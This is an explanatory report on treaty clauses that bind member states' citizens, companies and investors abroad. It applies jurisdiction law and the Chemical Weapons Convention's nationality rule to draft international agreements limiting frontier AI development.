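# Treaty clauses that bind members' citizens, companies and investors abroad

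## How far a state's law reaches beyond its borders

An anti-circumvention clause is a treaty provision that stops a member state's citizens, companies and investors from doing abroad what the treaty forbids at home. Treaties on chemical weapons, torture and corruption contain such rules. No AI treaty with such a clause is in force, and agreements to limit frontier AI development (training or research that advances the most capable AI systems) exist so far only as drafts. These agreements would need an anti-circumvention clause because researchers, companies and money can all move to a state that has not joined. Most of the evidence on how the clauses work comes from other fields, and they rest on fairly old rules about when a state may apply its law to people in another state.

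Suppose that state M has joined an agreement that caps the size of AI training runs, making it a member state, and that state N, a non-member state, has not. A developer in N trains a model above the cap, which N's law allows. This makes it a barred developer, meaning one doing work that the agreement forbids its members. The developer has three links to M. One of its researchers is a citizen of M who moved to N for the job. A company formed in N but owned by a parent company in M does part of the training work. And some of the developer's money came from a pension fund in M, which invested in a venture fund that bought shares in the developer.

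Suppose M carries out the agreement in the simplest way, with a law that bans training in M above the cap. The law would not cover the researcher, who writes her code in N, or the subsidiary, which is a company of N and runs its machines there. It would not cover the pension fund either, because the fund's managers work and signed the papers in M, but they only invested, and the law bans only training. Extending the law to more places would not change that, so M would have to extend it to investment to cover the fund.

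### Why the clause binds M and not N

The people drafting the agreement cannot solve the problem by having it forbid the training in N. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty does not create "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent" (United Nations, 1980). For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the members intend to bind the outside state and that the state expressly accept in writing. If N did that, it would in effect have joined the relevant part of the agreement.

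The agreement obliges a member state, which then has to pass a law that obliges its own citizens, companies and funds. A state can be bound by the agreement and still fail to pass that law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to extend its criminal law to its citizens' conduct abroad. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, leaves prosecutions to national courts. The OPCW (2014) reported that 121 member states, or 64 percent, had told it that they had extended their criminal law in this way.

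A treaty can also require too little. Cedric Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* contrasts the United Nations conventions on torture and corruption. The torture convention obliges members to extend their jurisdiction to crimes their nationals commit abroad. The corruption convention mostly leaves this optional, and makes it compulsory only where a member refuses to extradite a suspect solely because he is its national. An AI agreement modelled on the corruption convention would leave M free to do nothing about its researcher.

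### The grounds for making law

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's lawful power over people and events. International lawyers expect a state that makes law for conduct abroad to show a real connection to that conduct. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds for jurisdiction. The four that matter most here are territory, nationality, effects and universality.

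Territory is the ordinary ground for jurisdiction. A state may make law for everyone and everything inside its borders, including foreigners. This ground also covers offences that happen only partly inside the state. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, gives the example of a fraud run by mail or electronic message, over which both the state where it began and the state where it took effect may claim jurisdiction. On that reasoning, M can already regulate the pension fund's decision to invest and any instructions that the parent company sends from its head office. US courts have gone further, accepting cases whose link to the United States was an email that passed through an American server or a dollar payment that cleared through a bank in New York. Ryngaert thinks such links are too weak, because the people involved could hardly have foreseen whose law would apply to them, though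 he also notes that other states have rarely protested.

Under the nationality ground, a state may make law for its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, applies in this way to US citizens and residents and to businesses formed under US law or with their main office in the United States. Ryngaert calls the ground largely uncontested among states, although some scholars reject it. They object that a crime committed abroad does not necessarily disturb public order at home, so it is unclear why the home state should punish it. He replies that offenders may repeat the crime when they return, and that the state where the crime happened may expect the offender's home state to take some responsibility. These replies suit assault or theft better than AI training, which N has chosen to permit and does not want M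 to police. M would do better to argue that the danger the cap is meant to prevent would spread beyond N.

That argument leads to the effects ground, which allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect inside its territory. Competition law is the usual example: many states punish foreign price-fixing that raises prices for their own consumers. If the ground covered AI training, M would need no links and could ban the run in N whoever carried it out. That case would be hard to make, because the US Supreme Court's test for competition law requires that the foreign conduct was meant to produce a substantial domestic effect and did produce one, whereas M wants to stop a training run before it has done any harm. Oxman adds that most disputes over this ground concern economic effects, because economic activity in one state can affect many others. M could instead invoke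 the protective principle, a related ground that covers threats to a state's security. Its standard cases are espionage and counterfeiting, and international law sets no clear limit on which threats a state may name. But if a state used either ground against N's AI industry, N might do the same to that state's industry.

Under the universality principle, any state may punish piracy, slavery, genocide or torture, even if it has no connection to the crime, because states in general condemn these acts. Marco Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, asked whether the principle could cover people who helped non-member states make chemical weapons. He thought this unrealistic because customary law at that time still permitted states to produce them. The case for universal jurisdiction over large training runs is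 at least as weak today. Gestri also found that nationality was the only basis for jurisdiction over conduct abroad that the negotiators could generally agree on.

An AI agreement would probably also rely mainly on nationality. That works well for the researcher but poorly for the subsidiary, because a company formed in N is normally a national of N, and other states have protested claims of jurisdiction based on who owns a company. Ryngaert describes a rarer ground, anti-evasion, which lets a state deal with artificial arrangements that have no business purpose except to avoid its law. This might cover a shell company that the parent set up in N the week after the cap took effect, but probably not a subsidiary that had done real business there for years.

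### Making law and enforcing it

The rules above concern a state's power to make law. Its power to enforce that law, by arresting people, searching buildings or seizing property, is subject to a much stricter rule. The standard authority for this distinction is a case about a shipwreck.

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank. Eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France objected that Turkey had no power to try him, and the two governments put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of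 Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges divided equally in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The judgment laid down two propositions that lawyers still quote. A state may not, without permission, "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State", but it has "a wide measure of discretion" when it applies its law at home to things that happened elsewhere. Turkey had stayed within both, because the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish soil, and the arrest took place in a Turkish port. The court added that a warship at the scene would have broken international law if it had sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to investigate.

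The proposition about discretion has lost some support. Later treaties on the law of the sea did not adopt the ruling on collisions. Ryngaert observes that in practice states rely on a recognised ground for jurisdiction, as France wanted, following a draft convention that researchers at Harvard published in 1935. Oxman considers the theoretical question open, but thinks a state must show a sufficient link either way. The dispute hardly matters for a clause about citizens, because even Judge Loder, who dissented and thought the majority far too generous to Turkey, accepted that a state's criminal law may extend to offences its nationals commit abroad. A clause based on effects would not have this support from both sides.

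Nobody seriously disputes that a state needs another state's consent to enforce its laws there, and this is the rule that would cause M trouble. M may make it a crime for its citizen to work for the barred developer, but its police may not arrest her in N, search the subsidiary's offices or inspect the data centre unless N agrees. N has little reason to agree, since it declined to join the treaty. M can wait for her to come home, or it can act against what is already within its borders: her house and bank account if she has kept them, the parent company and the pension fund. Of the researcher, the parent company and the fund, the fund is the easiest to punish even though it has the most distant connection to the training run, while M may never catch the researcher who does the forbidden work.

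Collecting evidence is nearly as awkward. M could order the parent company to hand over records that it controls but keeps on servers in N. Several Western states already issue such orders or plan to, but Ryngaert considers their legality unsettled. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, customary law does not rank one state's rules above the other's when both have a valid claim. The researcher therefore remains subject to both M's and N's laws, even though only one of them permits her job.

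### Why a statute must mention conduct abroad

Even where international law allows M to cover its citizens in N, M's own courts may decide that its parliament never did so. Courts often assume that a statute applies only at home unless its text or context shows otherwise. In the United States this is called the presumption against extraterritoriality, and its strictest recent statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American manufacturer of remote controls for construction equipment, had sued a former distributor for using its trademarks around the world, and a jury awarded it about $96 million. The Court set the judgment aside, explaining that the presumption avoids friction with other countries and reflects the fact that legislators usually have domestic matters in mind.

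The test has two steps. A court first looks for a clear instruction from Congress that the provision covers foreign conduct. If it finds none, it identifies the conduct at the centre of the provision and asks whether that conduct took place in the United States. The trademark law's very broad reference to "commerce" did not count as a clear instruction.

The rule can also defeat serious criminal charges. In May 2026 a federal judge dismissed one of the charges against a man accused of building the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Holds that Federal Destruction of Property Statute Is Not Extraterritorial* explains, the statute behind that charge covered the bombing of property used in "interstate or foreign commerce" but did not clearly indicate that it applied abroad. The charges of destroying an aircraft survived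 because Congress had defined the aircraft covered to include some outside the United States.

A legislature can state in a law's text that it applies abroad, as Congress did in 1991 when it amended Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, to define "employee" to include US citizens working in foreign countries. Some US states have rejected the presumption that a law stops at the border for their own statutes. But an AI agreement's members would have many different legal systems, and its drafters could not count on every court to apply a ban on training to a laboratory abroad if the ban didn't mention foreign conduct. The safer course is to require each member to state in its law that the ban applies abroad.

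### What a clause has to specify

A clause of this kind needs to specify whom it binds, which acts it forbids, where it applies and what kind of penalty follows. The Chemical Weapons Convention does so in about a line, by requiring members to extend their criminal law to any activity the treaty prohibits when their nationals undertake it, anywhere in the world.

The word "nationals" does not always include companies. Gestri noticed that the 1991 draft of that rule covered only human beings, so a company could have done abroad what its employees could not. In the invented case, a clause about citizens would bind the researcher but not the parent company or the pension fund. The American bribery law avoids this problem by listing citizens, residents and businesses separately.

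A clause needs to define the forbidden acts with the same care, because courts may refuse to treat a ban on an act as a ban on helping with it. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided in June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that a statute allowing torture victims to sue did not make those who aid and abet torture liable. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the justices relied on the statute's text. The pension fund does not train anything, and arguably neither does the researcher if her employer conducts the run and she only prepares the data. To cover them, the clause needs to ban helping someone else do what the treaty forbids, and it should explicitly name paid work and investment.

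The simplest choice is for the law to apply anywhere, and exceptions cause problems. The 1991 amendment to Title VII excuses an employer when the law of the country where the job is located requires the discrimination. That is fair to a company facing conflicting laws, but in an AI agreement the same exception would let N free the subsidiary from M's law by ordering it to do the work.

Besides deterring people, the penalty can determine whether a state's law covers an act abroad. Many states apply their criminal law to citizens abroad only for serious offences, or only when the act is a crime in both countries. International law does not appear to require either limit, according to Ryngaert, but national codes contain them. The second limit would leave the clause with no effect in N, because the training is legal there. Under the first, an offence with a light sentence might not count as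 serious enough. The Turkish code at issue in the *Lotus* case had a similar threshold, covering a foreigner's offence abroad against Turkey or a Turkish subject only if the offence carried at least a year in prison. If an AI agreement let each member choose its own penalty, the same job in N could be a crime for one member's citizens and not for another's.

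## What draft AI agreements say about members' citizens, companies and money

The leading drafts of an AI agreement have no express rule for a member's citizens abroad and little on foreign subsidiaries or investment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the growing number of proposals since 2023, with particular attention to risk thresholds and regulations. Drafters have focused mostly on similar questions, such as how large a training run may be and how inspectors would check it. Their rules on people and money are shorter and need a close reading, because a phrase like "within its jurisdiction" can determine whether a member has to do anything about its researcher abroad.

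### Whom the MIRI draft binds

The most detailed draft, published in November 2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would join first and other states later. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a run), and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the cap. A company in N could therefore become a barred developer by repeating work that is several years old.

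A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so some gaps are to be expected. The web draft shares most of its articles with the November text but differs on a few points that affect people.

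Under Article I, a member must not develop superintelligence and must prevent others from doing so within its "borders and jurisdictions". It must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other members take against development in non-member states. MIRI explains that members need not enforce the ban on states that have not signed. A member could therefore comply by standing aside while other members put pressure on a non-member.

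Article VIII restricts research because better methods can let a developer train a strong model on much less hardware. Members may not conduct banned research or "assist, encourage, or share" it, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", supplying controlled tools or chips, or helping people to collaborate. The list is long because a project can spread across borders. If a company in one state hired someone in another who operated chips in a third, each government would still have a separate act to stop.

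This assistance ban (a rule against helping someone else do what the treaty forbids) applies to "Parties", which means states. Its list includes funding, and preparing data for a banned project is surely assistance, but the pension fund and the researcher in the invented case are not states. M would break the agreement if its science ministry gave a grant to a laboratory in N, but it would not obviously have done anything wrong if a private pension fund in M bought shares in the same laboratory.

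Another paragraph of Article VIII does make members control private parties, requiring each member to "prohibit and prevent" banned research by any entity "within its jurisdiction". It covers people who do the research but not people who help with it, so it does not cover private investors either. Other members could still cite Article I, which bars states from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). But that phrase is general, and the agreement's specific rules on assistance mention only states.

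The assistance ban also applies only to research. Article IV, which caps training runs, forbids members to carry out large runs or permit them within their jurisdiction, but it has no rule about assisting them. An investor who paid for a huge run that used well-known methods would arguably not be assisting research.

Article IX leaves punishment to each member. A national agency must "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from conducting restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate to the offence, and the member must pass any laws the agency needs. The article sets no minimum sentence and does not require members to make the research a crime. The penalties may also not cover citizens abroad, since a citizen of M who lives in N and works for a company there is hardly a "domestic" researcher in the ordinary sense.

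The same article lists ways to check on people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields, such as interviewing them or keeping track of their jobs. The If Anyone Builds It version covers "employment status and whereabouts", whereas the November text mentions only employment status. Tracking whereabouts would help an agency find out who had left for N, although a change of employer would often reveal the same thing. Neither version makes the tracking compulsory.

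Article XII includes asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps that members would normally try before resorting to sabotage or military force against anyone building superintelligence. Members may use them but don't have to. Visa bans would also do little for M, because they keep N's people out of M, and M's problem is that its own citizen has gone to N. Asset restrictions look more promising, though the article does not define the term. It would cover a freeze on the developer's bank accounts in M, and might also cover an order forbidding M's funds to buy the developer's shares.

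### Whether the duties travel with people

MIRI itself reads the draft more broadly. In a post of 25 November 2025 about the danger from non-member states, MIRI described the assistance rules as obligations that "travel with people and organizations". According to the post, "Parties and their persons" could not lawfully fund, host, supervise, teach or otherwise enable banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved to a non-member state to avoid the rules would risk arrest.

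The post cites the fourth paragraph of Article VIII, which bans assistance by "Parties" but does not mention "their persons". The equivalent paragraph of the web draft doesn't mention them either, and neither text has an express nationality clause. In its later summary, MIRI stays closer to the articles and describes each member's duty to enforce the research ban "within its jurisdiction".

The territorial reading seems more likely to prevail, and a member that preferred to do less could adopt it in good faith. Members must "prohibit and prevent" banned research, and M's police cannot prevent research in N. Few governments would accept a reading that put them in breach whenever one of their citizens took a job doing banned research abroad. The broader reading is still defensible. Under the nationality ground, "within its jurisdiction" might include the researcher in N, and Article I refers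 to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the drafters thought jurisdiction extended past the border.

On that reading, M may punish its researcher, because international law allows it to, but the agreement does not require it. Other members might choose differently, and N's laboratories could then recruit from those that left their citizens free to go. A member that wanted to punish its citizens could still fail if it copied Article VIII into its own law word for word, because its courts might limit the offence to acts on its own territory. The pension fund, by contrast, is within M's jurisdiction on any reading, but the agreement never clearly requires M to regulate private assistance.

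One added sentence could fix most of this. It could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording on nationals and extend it to companies formed under a member's law. It would need to cover research, assistance and large training runs. MIRI names the convention as the model for short-notice inspections and for settling disputes between members, but its draft leaves out the convention's rule on nationals.

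These research rules don't cover the subsidiary in N unless M claims jurisdiction through its owner, but the chip rules affect it. Article VI of the If Anyone Builds It draft sets a presumption against members selling AI chips to non-member states or to "entities outside a Party State". The subsidiary is such an entity even though its parent is in M, so it would struggle to buy new chips from any member. It could keep using the chips it already had, and its parent could keep sending it money and staff.

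In a footnote, the same drafters suggest that members might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. If states agreed, they might claim the power to prosecute a researcher of any nationality, including a citizen of N. States show no sign of agreeing, and many governments now encourage the companies that are trying to build such systems.

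### Drafts that rely on compute and trade

Other drafts have even less on people. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban that starts at the same level, 10²⁴ FLOP. Each member undertakes to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the cap. This clause has no geographic limit, so it could in theory oblige M to ban such work by its citizens anywhere. A later article of the draft suggests a narrower duty, because it makes members responsible for regulating developers who act "under said State Party's jurisdiction". The draft has no rule on nationals abroad, subsidiaries or investors, and sets no penalties.

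The treaty would still hurt the barred developer, which would lose its customers in M because nobody there could lawfully possess or use its model. Members would also have to report to the United Nations Security Council anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous systems, and the treaty does not limit that duty to suspects at home.

The lack of a nationality clause matters more in this treaty than in most because the treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Nearly every country could then be a non-member, and a researcher in one of the two member states could avoid the treaty's rules by moving to almost any other country. Like MIRI, Miotti took some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its rule on nationals.

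*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with an international agency's safeguards. Belfield worries about "compute havens", states that would attract developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. A haven could not rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

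The Secure Chips Agreement has no provisions on people, subsidiaries or capital. The domestic rules that Belfield proposes alongside it come closer to covering companies. He asks how a government can make AI systems safe when they are trained in its territory or by companies headquartered there. The second case would give M a reason to regulate the parent company, but Belfield does not work out what duties the parent would have when its subsidiary trains a system in N.

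Chip controls also make people with AI expertise more valuable. Belfield accepts that the controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into training with less computing power. He thinks smuggling is fairly small so far and that independent chip industries are years or decades away. The research is harder to dismiss, because a state that cannot buy enough chips has a strong reason to hire people who know how to manage with fewer.

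*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, relies mainly on trade. A group of countries led by the United States would together build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap in the MIRI and Miotti drafts. Non-members that stayed under the threshold and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the project's models. Non-members that broke either condition would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

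This puts pressure on N's government, which might restrain its developers. But countries keep their good standing if they have "not themselves" tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and it is unclear whether a private company's training run would count against N. The draft treaty does not stop M's citizens from working in N or M's funds from investing there. Companies and individuals could buy shares in the joint project, which gives investors an alternative.

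Forethought's essay about the draft treaty lists threats that other countries could make to persuade the United States to join, including a ban on their own citizens working on American AI projects. The United States would be the intended leader of the treaty's project, and the draft treaty itself contains no such ban aimed at states that stay out.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The heaviest penalties are in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from September 2026 sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines broadly enough to include a system that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had clear rules and a review process in place. Anyone who violated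 or tried to circumvent these bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

The sponsors' summary does not mention Americans who work abroad. "Person or entity" is broad, but after *Abitron* a court would probably confine the ban to conduct in the United States unless the bill's text clearly covers foreign conduct. The ban on circumvention might help prosecutors against a company that planned its move overseas from a head office in California, because the planning would have happened in the United States. It would be less useful against an engineer who simply accepted a job at a foreign laboratory.

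Some countries prosecute their citizens for crimes abroad only if the crimes are serious. If those countries copied the 20-year maximum sentence, the offence would easily qualify. To get all its members to prosecute, an AI agreement could require them to set a maximum sentence of at least a certain length. None of the treaty drafts does this. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world, so a treaty could still add a rule for citizens abroad to American law later.

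### Why cover people and money at all

The case for an anti-circumvention clause starts with how few people can advance frontier AI. MIRI warns that if even a few of them moved to non-member states, projects there would benefit disproportionately. The If Anyone Builds It text cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's guess about whom he would trust, and the number who could do the job passably must be larger. The number also matters less as AI systems take over more of the research. Still, if the true figure is anywhere near the hundreds, a rule that kept a few dozen people at home could be worth having.

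A member government might also cheat by quietly moving banned research to a non-member state that inspectors cannot enter. MIRI fears that such arrangements would undermine the trust the agreement depends on. A clause on nationals and companies would let other members demand that M explain what its citizens were doing in N, and M could no longer answer that their work was none of its concern. The clause would not open N's laboratories to inspection. Both problems get worse over time. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, and in that time a laboratory in N could recruit a new generation of researchers.

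One argument for covering people as well as chips is that a state with little computing power might catch up through research. In its post, MIRI expected that such a state would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage. A month later, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that catch-up algorithmic progress might run at 60-fold a year. If that means the computing needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 60 each year, a developer with a thousandth of the computing power could match today's models in less than two years. A state cut off from most of the world's researchers would surely take longer, but how much longer would depend on whom it could hire.

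The treaty drafts contain less about money, although Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Many non-member states would struggle to raise such sums without foreign investors. American rules already restrict some investment in foreign AI companies, but none of the drafts places similar restrictions on private investors.

N's government would object that the members were regulating outsiders, because their rules would help decide whom N's companies could hire and who could finance them, even though N never joined. Belfield anticipates a similar complaint about his chip agreement. Critics might call it "arrogant overreaching", as some have called the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects that states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, could resent limits on their access.

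M has a good reply in the researcher's case. It would be making law only for its own citizen, and N could still permit the work and hire everyone else. N would lose a recruit, but it has no legal claim on another country's engineers. M can say much the same about the pension fund, which is on M's territory. The reply is weaker for the subsidiary, and M would have a stronger case if it put the duty on the parent company.

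The objection is much stronger against Article XII of MIRI's draft. MIRI says the article would let members carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, including those in states that never joined, in an emergency or after other methods had failed. MIRI calls this self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that accepted this argument would readily tell its own citizens where they may work, though governments might accept that milder rule even if they rejected the argument. Oddly, the draft sets out conditions for military strikes in some detail, while the rule about citizens appears only in a blog post.

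Members could also pay researchers to stay, which raises no question of jurisdiction. MIRI suggests funding placements in safer research for former AI developers, which would force non-member states to offer more to recruit them. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work after the Cold War. This suggestion also comes from the post, and Articles VIII and IX do not oblige any member to fund the placements.

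The table compares the drafts by whom they bind, what they forbid, where they apply and what penalty follows.

| Draft | Who | Which acts | Where | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, November 2025 agreement | Member states, and entities within their jurisdiction | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and banned research; for states only, assisting that research | "Within its jurisdiction" for private parties; no limit of place for assistance by states | Each member's choice, for "domestic" researchers and organisations |
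| If Anyone Builds It, web draft | As in the November agreement | Same training cap, with a wider list of restricted research | As in the November agreement, with optional tracking of researchers' whereabouts | As in the November agreement |
| Miotti, compute-cap treaty | Member states, and developers under their jurisdiction | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | No place in the main ban; "jurisdiction" in a later article | None |
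| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | Member states as exporters | Exporting large quantities of advanced chips to states outside the safeguards | Exports from member states | Loss of chip imports for states outside the safeguards |
| Forethought, draft treaty | Member states, with trade pressure on non-members | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | No express rule | Loss of benefits and AI-related trade for non-members that go over the threshold |
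| Sanders and Casar, US bill | Any "person or entity" | Developing or deploying superintelligence; breaking the pause; attempts to circumvent either | No mention of conduct abroad in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

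## Criminal law that follows citizens abroad

MIRI and Miotti borrowed several ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its rule on nationals. The rule is in Article VII, which sets out what each member must do in its own law, and has applied since the convention came into force in 1997. It is the obvious model for an AI agreement because nearly every state has joined the convention and the OPCW has tracked how many have implemented the rule.

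### The three duties in Article VII

The first paragraph of the article, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, has three parts. Under part (a), a member must forbid people and companies "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction" to do anything that the convention forbids to members, and must pass penal laws to that effect. This applies to foreigners in those places as well as to citizens. Under part (b), a member must "not permit" forbidden activity in any place under its control, which would include land that its army occupies. Under part (c), a member must extend its penal law to forbidden activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". A natural person is a human being, not a company or other legal person.

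Part (b) does not cover the subsidiary's data centre in N, because "control" here means a state's control of a place, and a company from M does not put N's land under M's control by buying a building there. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the words "not permit" in part (b) require a member to take active steps, and that they are as strict as the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in the Biological Weapons Convention. Part (c) has no such wording. Under it, M would have to make the researcher's work in N a crime, but would not clearly have to stop her.

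It may not have to prosecute her either. The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note to members from its director-general, bases a duty to prosecute on part (b), which covers only places that a member controls.

Part (c) extends whatever penal law a member has enacted under part (a), so the same conduct is criminal for everyone in M and for M's citizens in N. It lists no crimes of its own. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy this to save work, though any gap in the home law would then exist abroad too. The convention also leaves the penalty to each member. According to the OPCW's note, penal legislation can involve either criminal or administrative sanctions, so a member could perhaps comply by fining its citizens.

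The same note says that part (c) covers human beings but not companies, and does not explain why. One likely reason is that many legal systems in the early 1990s did not accept that a company could commit a crime. That can't be the whole reason, because part (a) covers companies at home. The negotiators may also have wanted to avoid an argument about which state a company belongs to. Some states go by where the company is registered and others by where its managers work, so two members could both have claimed the same company, or neither could have.

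The phrase "in conformity with international law" mainly leaves the rules on enforcement unchanged, so M could not cite part (c) as permission to arrest its citizen in N. It can hardly be meant to question nationality jurisdiction, which the OPCW calls universally accepted. A citizen of M who worked in a government laboratory in N might rely on the phrase to claim the immunity that foreign courts often give to officials. The phrase does not make N's consent to the work a defence, but M would have to make sure that its own criminal code did not do so either.

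### Helping someone else

Under Article I, members may never make, keep or use chemical weapons, or "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids to members. This assistance ban, in Article I(1)(d), binds states. If M's defence ministry sent engineers to a weapons programme in N, M would break it. If one engineer went on his own initiative, M would not have assisted anybody, because international law does not normally treat a private person's acts as acts of the state.

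Article VII obliges M to forbid private persons to do anything Article I forbids M to do, including helping. Part (a) makes the engineer's help a crime if he gives it from M, and part (c) makes it a crime if he gives it in N. M breaks the convention if it has no such law, but not merely because he went. The MIRI draft has a similar ban on assistance by states but does not require them to extend it to private parties.

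The ban on helping covers any activity "prohibited to a State Party", even when the country carrying it out has not joined the convention. N is not a member, so it breaks no treaty by making nerve gas, but an engineer from M who helps is still helping with something the convention prohibits to members. If an AI agreement instead banned only help with "violations", a researcher from M could reply that her employer was violating nothing.

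Britain seems to have faced a version of this problem. A person who helps with a crime is normally guilty as an accessory, but a foreigner who makes a chemical weapon in his own country commits no crime under British law, so a British citizen who helped him would arguably not be an accessory. Section 50 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001), which appears in Better Regulation's *Assisting or inducing certain weapons-related acts overseas*, makes it an offence to aid or incite a foreigner to do something abroad that would break Britain's weapons laws if a British person did it. Section 51 lets British courts try the offence even when the help took place outside the country. An AI law could similarly make it an offence to help a foreigner with a training run abroad that would be illegal if a company from M carried it out.

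Article I(1)(d) does not specify how much help is prohibited. Its phrase "in any way" could cover a person who cleans the factory, and states still dispute whether the similar ban in the cluster munitions treaty covers investment.

### What Britain and the United States added

Both countries have gone further than Article VII requires, in different ways. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to develop, produce, use or possess a chemical weapon, and a reprint in the papers of the Hong Kong Legislative Council gives the maximum penalty as life imprisonment. Section 3 of the act, *Application of section 2*, applies the offence to acts abroad by British nationals, and also by Scottish partnerships and companies formed under British law, which the treaty does not require. A British company that worked on chemical weapons through a branch in N would commit the offence, but a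 subsidiary formed in N would not, because it is not a British company.

Section 37 of the act also binds people who work for the government. Sims recounts that this was vigorously debated after the government published its original proposal for consultation in 1995. Campaigners successfully argued that defence scientists, soldiers and ministers should never be able to plead government service as an excuse, and they pointed to Australian and Canadian laws that already bound the Crown. An AI agreement would need a similar provision if its members feared that a government might quietly send its own scientists to work in a non-member state.

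American law also covers nationals abroad, but the U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* adds two grounds for jurisdiction. The United States may prosecute people of any nationality who use a chemical weapon against an American abroad or against property that the federal government owns, leases or uses. The penalty is imprisonment for any term of years, or death or life imprisonment if someone dies. The statute is less clear about companies than the British one. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) count a corporation as a "person", but they take the meaning of "national of the United States" from immigration law, which mainly concerns human beings. An American company acting abroad may therefore fall outside the nationality rule, although the ban plainly covers it at home.

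The American chapter also contains measures that M could usefully copy. The government can ask a court for an injunction against forbidden conduct or preparations for it. A court that convicts someone must order the forfeiture of property used in the offence or gained from it. The president may suspend or revoke an offender's right to export goods and technology from the United States, even if the offender is an American living abroad. Similar powers would let M act against the researcher's house or bank account in M. But it would usually need to convict her first, and many countries are reluctant to try people in their absence.

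A few states went much further. Sweden's criminal code lets Swedish courts try a crime against the convention no matter who committed it or where. According to the OPCW, Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland have taken the same approach. The convention does not require or forbid this.

### How many members have complied

By November 1998, more than 18 months after the convention came into force, only 40 of its 119 members had told the OPCW about their laws. The OPCW's lawyers found that only 18 of the texts they reviewed extended criminal law to citizens abroad. Five years later Sims called the general state of national legislation "unacceptable" because only 42 members had laws covering all the key areas.

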